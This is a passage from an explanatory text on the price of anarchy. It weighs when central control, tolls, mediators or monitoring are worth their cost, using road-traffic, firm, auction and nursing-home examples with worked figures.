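With degree 4, there is always an equilibrium within 5 times the optimum, but no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find an outcome within 51 times the optimum. So even when the price of stability is low, a planner may be unable to find a comparably good outcome in a reasonable time.

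In games with finitely many players, marginal-cost tolls always make the optimum an equilibrium, but they can also create bad equilibria. An example is the three-player game with a delay of x on each u, as before, and 2x on each v. Without tolls, the outcome where everybody takes the large bundle is not an equilibrium, because each player has a delay of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 and could cut it to 2 + 6 = 8 by switching. Marginal-cost tolls charge each user the delay they cause to the others. With them, the large bundle comes to 9 plus tolls of 2 + 2, or 13, and switching alone to the small bundle would come to 8 plus tolls of 1 + 4, also 13. Everybody taking the large bundle is now an equilibrium, with a total delay of 27 instead of the 9 that the small bundles would give. This ratio of 3 is higher than any affine game reaches without tolls. The problem fades when there are many players and each has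 a negligible effect.

Taxes based only on information about the taxed resource are almost as good as the optimal ones, guaranteeing a price of anarchy of at most 2.012 for affine costs and 5.101 for polynomial costs of degree 2. Paccagnan and Gairing point to a 2021 study by Axhausen and colleagues as a real-world test of charges that depend on congestion. Paccagnan and Gairing's own guarantee includes only the players' delays, so they assume, as in marginal-cost pricing, that the tax revenue is not lost.

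The figures of 2 and 52 come from resources with very few users, where one more person makes a big difference. If each resource costs ax + b with x users, and a is at most a share q of a lone user's cost a + b, the factor is only 1 + q. For a road on which the first car adds 1 per cent to the empty travel time, the factor is about 1.01.

For roads that follow the BPR formula with B = 0.15 and a capacity of k cars, the Poisson expression gives a factor of about 1 + 3.5/k, or 1.0035 when the capacity is 1,000 cars. On such roads a planner can compute a nearly optimal plan, and computable taxes can guarantee a nearly optimal equilibrium without anyone having to enforce the plan.

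## When is central control worth its cost?

Even where a planner can compute a nearly optimal plan, as on busy roads, the plan is worth having only if it would save more than it costs to run. A bound on the price of anarchy puts an upper limit on that saving before anyone designs the plan.

### A ceiling on the savings

If the price of anarchy is at most ρ, even perfect control can remove at most a fraction 1 − 1/ρ of the current total cost E. The table gives this limit for several types of game.

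| Type of game | Price of anarchy at most | Most that control can save |
|---|---|---|
| Data links with half their capacity spare | 1.21 | 17% |
| Roads with affine travel times, many small drivers | 1.333 | 25% |
| Roads with travel times of degree 4, many small drivers | 2.151 | 53% |
| Affine congestion games in which each player counts | 2.5 | 60% |
| The same with costs of degree 4 | about 268 | 99.6% |

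Central control is not worthwhile if it costs more than the most it could add to welfare. In games where players maximize benefits, if every equilibrium reaches at least a fraction g of the optimal welfare, control can raise welfare by at most 1/g − 1 of its equilibrium level. For a first-price auction of one good with independent values, that is about 16 per cent.

The ceiling holds only if people are at an equilibrium or have little regret. In the earlier example, drivers react too strongly and swing between two roads, and their average journey takes 15.4 times as long as at the optimum. Control could cut that time by 94 per cent, far more than the 53 per cent in the table.

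Central control may not be worthwhile even when the maximum possible saving for that type of game is high. In a small network in slides by Roughgarden, two drivers have a total travel time of 28 at equilibrium and 24 at the optimum. Perfect control would save 14 per cent, although the maximum for this type of game is 60 per cent.

To decide whether control does pay, we need an estimate r of the actual price of anarchy, the factor a by which the planner's real plan costs more than the optimum, and the yearly cost K of running the system. The net gain is

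E · (1 − a/r) − K.

Suppose a town has 40,000 commuters who each drive for an hour a day, 250 days a year, and value an hour at £10. Then E is £100 million a year. If travel times are of degree 4, the ceiling on savings is £53 million, so a control system that costs £3 million a year passes the first test. But suppose r is 1.05 and the planner's plan is 2 per cent worse than the optimum. The optimum costs £95.2 million and the plan £97.1 million, so the plan saves £2.9 million. After paying for the system, the town loses £0.1 million a year. If r is 1.10, the town gains £4.3 million a year.

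The planner's own errors matter most when r is close to 1. If r were 1.005, as in the simulation of Sioux Falls at median traffic, the same plan would cost £101.5 million and make journeys longer than selfish routing does, even if the system were free to run.

### What a planner has to know

Calculating the social optimum assumes that the planner already has all the data. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that society faces a different problem, because nobody ever has all the data. Each person knows something that others do not, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Hayek called this "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". It changes from day to day, and statistics cannot convey it to a central authority, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in ways that matter for the decision.

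A variant of Pigou's two roads illustrates the value of such knowledge. Half the drivers are in a hurry and value an hour at £20, and the others value it at £5. If everybody takes the narrow road, the average driver loses time worth £12.50. A planner who cannot tell who is in a hurry sends a random half down the highway, which cuts the average to £9.38. A planner who can tell sends the drivers who are not in a hurry, which cuts it to £7.50. The planner without this knowledge therefore misses more than a third of the possible gain.

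A £5 toll on the narrow road separates the drivers who are in a hurry from those who are not. Asking them would not work, because they would all claim to be in a hurry. When half the drivers use the narrow road, it saves half an hour, which is worth £10 to a driver in a hurry and £2.50 to one who is not. The result is optimal as long as the toll money is not lost to society. The planner needs to know only that the right toll is between £2.50 and £10.

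Hayek made the same point about prices in general. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, though few of them know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. This argument favours prices over orders, but it doesn't support leaving people alone where there is no price. Drivers on an untolled road, for example, get no signal of the delay they cause others. Hayek also accepted that a body of experts may have the best scientific knowledge, so central control has less of a disadvantage where a few measurements capture most of what matters, as on a motorway with traffic sensors.

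### Headquarters or divisions

People who know the local circumstances can report them, but they may shade their reports to influence the decision. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, modelled this for a firm with two divisions. Each division has local conditions θ that only its manager knows, for instance the tastes of customers in its region. Two decisions, d₁ and d₂, have to suit these conditions but also each other. Division 1 loses

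(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ · (d₁ − d₂)²,

and the loss for division 2 has the same form. The number δ measures how important coordination is. Each manager puts a weight w on their own division's loss and 1 − w on the other's, so a manager with w = 1/2 is unbiased and one with w = 1 cares only about their own division. Either the managers talk to each other and each makes one decision, or both report to headquarters, which makes both decisions and wants the lowest total loss.

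Managers who expect headquarters to compromise between their two divisions exaggerate their local conditions to pull the compromise towards their own division. Headquarters knows that they exaggerate, so it learns only roughly what the conditions are. The more coordination matters, the more headquarters favors a compromise and the more the managers exaggerate. When the managers talk directly to each other, the more coordination matters, the less reason they have to mislead, because a mismatch hurts both divisions and each manager wants to know what the other will do.

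The table gives the total loss from Alonso and colleagues' formulas, in units of the combined variance of the two divisions' local conditions.

| δ | w | Perfectly informed planner | Headquarters decides | Managers decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.158 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.421 | 0.420 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.460 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.488 | 0.558 | 0.572 |

When δ = 1 and managers care only about their own divisions, a perfectly informed planner would cut the loss by 20 per cent compared with leaving the decisions to the managers, but the real headquarters cuts it by only 8 per cent. When δ = 0.1, the perfectly informed planner would still cut the loss by 9 per cent, but the real headquarters increases it by 5 per cent. A price of anarchy above 1 therefore does not prove that an actual planner could do better, even an unpaid one with no interests of their own.

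Alonso and colleagues proved that headquarters does better only if coordination is important and the managers are strongly biased. If w is below 17/28 (about 0.61), the managers do better for every finite δ above zero, however large. This contradicts the common view that a strong need for coordination calls for a central authority. Alonso and colleagues cite General Motors, where Alfred Sloan set up a committee in 1923 for engineers from different divisions to exchange ideas, while the division managers kept their authority.

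The result depends on headquarters being unable to commit in advance to how it will use the reports. If it could commit, it could do at least as well as the managers by promising to make the decisions they would have made. In some cases the differences are also small, and a firm's choice may then depend on factors outside the model, such as the cost of a headquarters.

### The cost of communication and monitoring

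Yu (2018), in *The Price of Governance*, tried to put the cost of control on the same footing as the cost of anarchy. Yu calls the cost of communication, as a fraction of what full central control would need, the "price of monarchy". The "price of governance" combines it with the price of anarchy, which Yu defines as the share of the optimum that is lost and not as the ratio used here:

price of governance = √(anarchy² + monarchy²).

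In one simulation, 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid learned by trial and error to agree on a common action. Yu divided the grid into square blocks, each with a governor who collected the agents' choices, compared results with another governor and steered the block towards the more successful action. Larger blocks brought more agents into agreement but needed communication over longer distances. Yu's fitted curve puts the share of agents outside the common convention at about 66 per cent with no communication, 22 per cent at a tenth of the communication cost of full control, and 10 per cent at the full cost. A tenth of the cost therefore gives roughly four fifths of the benefit of full control. The price of governance was lowest with blocks of 7 × 7.

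The second simulation had 900 people deciding each night whether to go to a bar with room for 540, and the pattern was the same. Both simulations are small, and the best block size depends on the formula for combining the two prices. One price is a share of agents and the other is a share of distance, so weighting them equally is an arbitrary choice. If communication counted twice as much, the best point on Yu's fitted curve would move from about 13 per cent of the full communication cost to about 8 per cent. The formula for the town's commuters avoids this problem because everything in it is in pounds.

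A larger system needs more monitoring, but mistakes in it may also spread further. Tchuente (2025), in *Too Big to Monitor?*, models a regulator who oversees n units, such as nursing homes, and chooses between cheap local monitoring and more expensive central monitoring. Effort in one home encourages effort in the others, with a strength q between 0 and 1. Tchuente assumes that central monitoring makes use of these spillovers and that local monitoring, in the basic model, does not. With the best amount of monitoring, welfare is

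n/(1 − q) + n²φ²/(2K(1 − q)²),

where φ is the effectiveness of monitoring and K reflects its cost. Local monitoring has q = 0 and a lower K. As q approaches 1, welfare under central monitoring grows without limit, so there is always a threshold beyond which central monitoring is better. If φ = 1, central monitoring costs twice as much as local monitoring (K = 2 instead of 1) and there are ten homes, the threshold is q = 0.27.

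Tchuente also states that the threshold falls as the network grows, so a large enough network always needs central monitoring. That does not follow from the formula, because the proof treats welfare under local monitoring as growing in proportion to n, while the formula also has an n² term for it. In the example, the threshold rises with size, from 0.19 for two homes to 0.29 for 100. In this model, the case for central monitoring depends on strong spillovers, not on size itself.

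In Tchuente's data on American nursing homes, the number of homes that federal regulators single out as persistently poor rises slowly with the number of homes in a county until the county has about seven, then much faster. For chains under common ownership, the increase speeds up at about 34 homes. Inspection results also vary more and get worse more often in large counties, but they vary less in large chains, contrary to the model's prediction. All these homes answer to the same federal regulator, so the data cannot show whether more central monitoring would have prevented the failures.

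### Planners who can cheat

The planner in the definition of the price of anarchy carries out the plan as promised. A real planner may have reasons not to, and the people it controls may be unable to tell. For example, suppose the two highest bids in a second-price auction are 100 and 60. The winner should pay 60, but the auctioneer can claim that the second-highest bid was 99 and charge that instead. The winner sees only their own bid and the price, so they can't tell that the auctioneer lied.

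Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call a mechanism credible if whoever runs it has nothing to gain from breaking the rules in ways that no single participant could detect. They quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full mail bid on every lot, even when it was well above the next bid. Among auctions that maximise the seller's expected revenue and in which only the winner pays, they proved that none can have all of these properties:

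- every bidder submits a single sealed bid
- bidding your true value is the best strategy whatever the others do
- the auction is credible

Bidders in a first-price auction have reason to bid less than their true value. A second-price auction makes truthful bidding optimal but isn't credible. An ascending auction is both truthful and credible, but it can't be run with a single sealed bid from each bidder. It is credible even if the auctioneer talks to each bidder separately by telephone, because an invented bid may make the last real bidder drop out.

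Bounds on the price of anarchy show how much welfare can be lost when bidders distrust the auctioneer. If bidders expect the auctioneer to charge the winner's full bid every time, they will bid as they would in a first-price auction. With one good and independent values, welfare can then fall to 86.5 per cent of the optimum, but no lower.

Even the first-price auction is credible only under certain conditions. In *Credible Auctions*, everybody knows the lowest price that the seller should accept. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) lets the seller have a private cost. In its example, the cost is either 0 or 0.7, and each of two bidders values the good at 1 or 2 with equal probability. A seller with a cost of 0 should set a minimum price of 1, and one with a cost of 0.7 should set it at 2. Suppose the seller's cost is 0 and the first bidder has offered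 5/3. The seller can tell the second bidder that the minimum is 2. Half the time that bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller accepts the first offer. This raises the average price from 5/3 to 11/6, and neither bidder can detect the trick.

Bidders who expect a seller to cheat will offer less, so the seller ends up worse off for being able to cheat. Banchio and colleagues proved that no sealed-bid auction can be both credible and optimal for a seller with a private cost. The ascending auction can still be both, and so can the first-price auction if the seller publicly announces the minimum price. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) studies a related remedy, a channel that lets any buyer send messages to all the others. Without it, an auctioneer who controls all communication can pose as a buyer. An institution that makes cheating visible may thus provide the benefits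 of control at lower cost than a more powerful authority.

### Advice instead of orders

A trusted adviser who cannot force anybody, such as the mediator in a correlated equilibrium, may achieve much of what a planner could. The earlier game of Chicken shows how much a mediator can help. In that game, each driver gets 6 if both swerve, 2 for swerving alone, 7 for going straight alone and 0 in a crash.

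Without a mediator, the best equilibrium is for each driver to swerve with probability 2/3, which gives an expected total of 9.33. Suppose that, with probability 1/2, a mediator tells both drivers to swerve, and otherwise tells one of them, chosen at random, to go straight and the other to swerve. A driver told to swerve knows there is a 2/3 chance that the other was told the same. Swerving then has an expected payoff of (2/3) · 6 + (1/3) · 2 = 14/3, and going straight has the same, (2/3) · 7 = 14/3, so the driver has no reason to disobey. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so that driver obeys too. The expected total is 10.5, the most that any such advice can achieve. A planner who could force both to swerve would get 12.

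*On the Value of Correlation* (2012) names the two steps. The mediation value is the best total with advice divided by the best without it, here 10.5/9.33 = 9/8. The enforcement value is the optimum divided by the best total with advice, here 12/10.5 = 8/7. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (2013) applies the same two measures to costs. If a trusted mediator is available, compulsion should be compared with the 10.5 that advice achieves, so in this game it adds 1.5 to the total, not 2.67.

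Learning can sometimes replace the mediator, since some learning methods lead to correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* describes one in which players switch to each alternative strategy with a probability proportional to their regret at not having used it in the past. But these methods are not guaranteed to reach the best correlated equilibrium. In Chicken, the total payoff in a correlated equilibrium can be as high as 10.5 or as low as 7.2. The lowest total arises when the drivers crash a fifth of the time and exactly one of them swerves the rest of the time. A mediator may therefore be worth having even for players who learn well.

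A stronger kind of mediator makes the decision for those who choose to delegate it, while everyone else decides for themselves. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes such mediators as a middle ground between anarchy and central planning. One reason it gives against full central planning is that a planner without full information about people's preferences may choose worse outcomes.

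### Who pays for the optimum

In Pigou's example, the planner's scheme made nobody worse off. That depends on the numbers. Let the narrow road take x hours as before and the highway take 1.8 hours. At equilibrium everybody takes the narrow road and travels for an hour. The optimum puts 90 per cent of the drivers on the narrow road, where they travel for 0.9 hours, and 10 per cent on the highway. The average is

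0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.99 hours.

The planner cuts total travel time by 1 per cent by sending a tenth of the drivers onto the highway, which makes their trips 80 per cent longer. Those drivers each lose 48 minutes, and the others each save six.

The drivers could take turns, each using the highway one day in ten. Everybody would then gain, but only 36 seconds a day on average. A driver could save 54 minutes by cheating on a highway day, so the planner would need strict enforcement for a tiny gain. If the planner instead ruled out any trip more than 50 per cent longer than at present, nobody could use the highway and the whole saving would disappear.

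Roughgarden proved a limit on this unfairness for drivers who share one start and one destination. If travel times are polynomials of degree p with no negative coefficients, no trip at the optimum takes more than p + 1 times as long as trips take at equilibrium. The proof uses the marginal cost of a route, which is the total travel time that one more driver would add. All the routes in use at the optimum have the same marginal cost M, which is at least the travel time of each route and at most p + 1 times that time. Suppose some trip took more than p + 1 times the equilibrium time L. Then M would be more than (p + 1) · L, so every trip would take longer than L and the optimum would be worse than the equilibrium, which is impossible.

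For degree 4, the optimum can make a driver's trip at most five times as long as at equilibrium, and some examples come arbitrarily close to that limit. If the narrow road takes x⁴ hours when a fraction x of drivers use it, and the highway always takes 4.5 hours, the optimum sends 2.6 per cent of drivers on a trip 4.5 times as long as before and cuts total travel time by 0.6 per cent. The unfairness has no upper limit if travel times can rise arbitrarily steeply with traffic.

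Unfair plans are also harder to trust. A driver ordered to take the highway cannot tell whether the planner assigned places on the narrow road at random or sold them. Publishing the traffic on each road would confirm the totals but not show who got which route. A toll whose revenue is shared equally avoids this problem because drivers choose their own routes. In the example, the toll would have to be worth 0.9 hours, and returning the revenue would leave every driver 0.01 hours better off.

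### Where the case for control is strongest

When the price of anarchy is unbounded, equilibria can be arbitrarily worse than the social optimum. This happens in some prisoner's dilemmas, in games where a resource becomes much worse when a second user arrives, and in simultaneous auctions of goods that are worth much more together. Even very burdensome control can be worthwhile in these games, although a partial measure may work as well, as it does on Pigou's roads when travel time rises very steeply with traffic.

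Whether central control is worth its cost can also depend on the objective. In the earlier example of 100 people without regret and 100 servers, control could cut the total cost by 47 per cent but the longest queue by 90 per cent. A planner who cares about the longest queue therefore needs a bound for that objective.

Rare disasters are another reason for central control, and measurements in ordinary times leave them out. Suppose a power network costs 105 a day when independent companies run it and 100 a day under a central operator. A collapse costs 100,000, and its chance on any day is 1 in 1,000 with independent companies and 1 in 5,000 with a central operator. The expected daily cost is then 205 with independent companies and 120 with a central operator, a ratio of 1.71. With independent companies, about 69 per cent of years would pass without a collapse, and measurements from those years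 would give a ratio of only 1.05.

The comparison depends on the probability of a collapse, which is very hard to estimate and which central control does not always lower. If that probability were 1 in 900 under a central operator, because one wrong decision affects the whole network, the expected daily cost with control would be 211. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* gives the concentration of power as a second reason for stopping short of central planning, since an attacker then needs to capture only one target.
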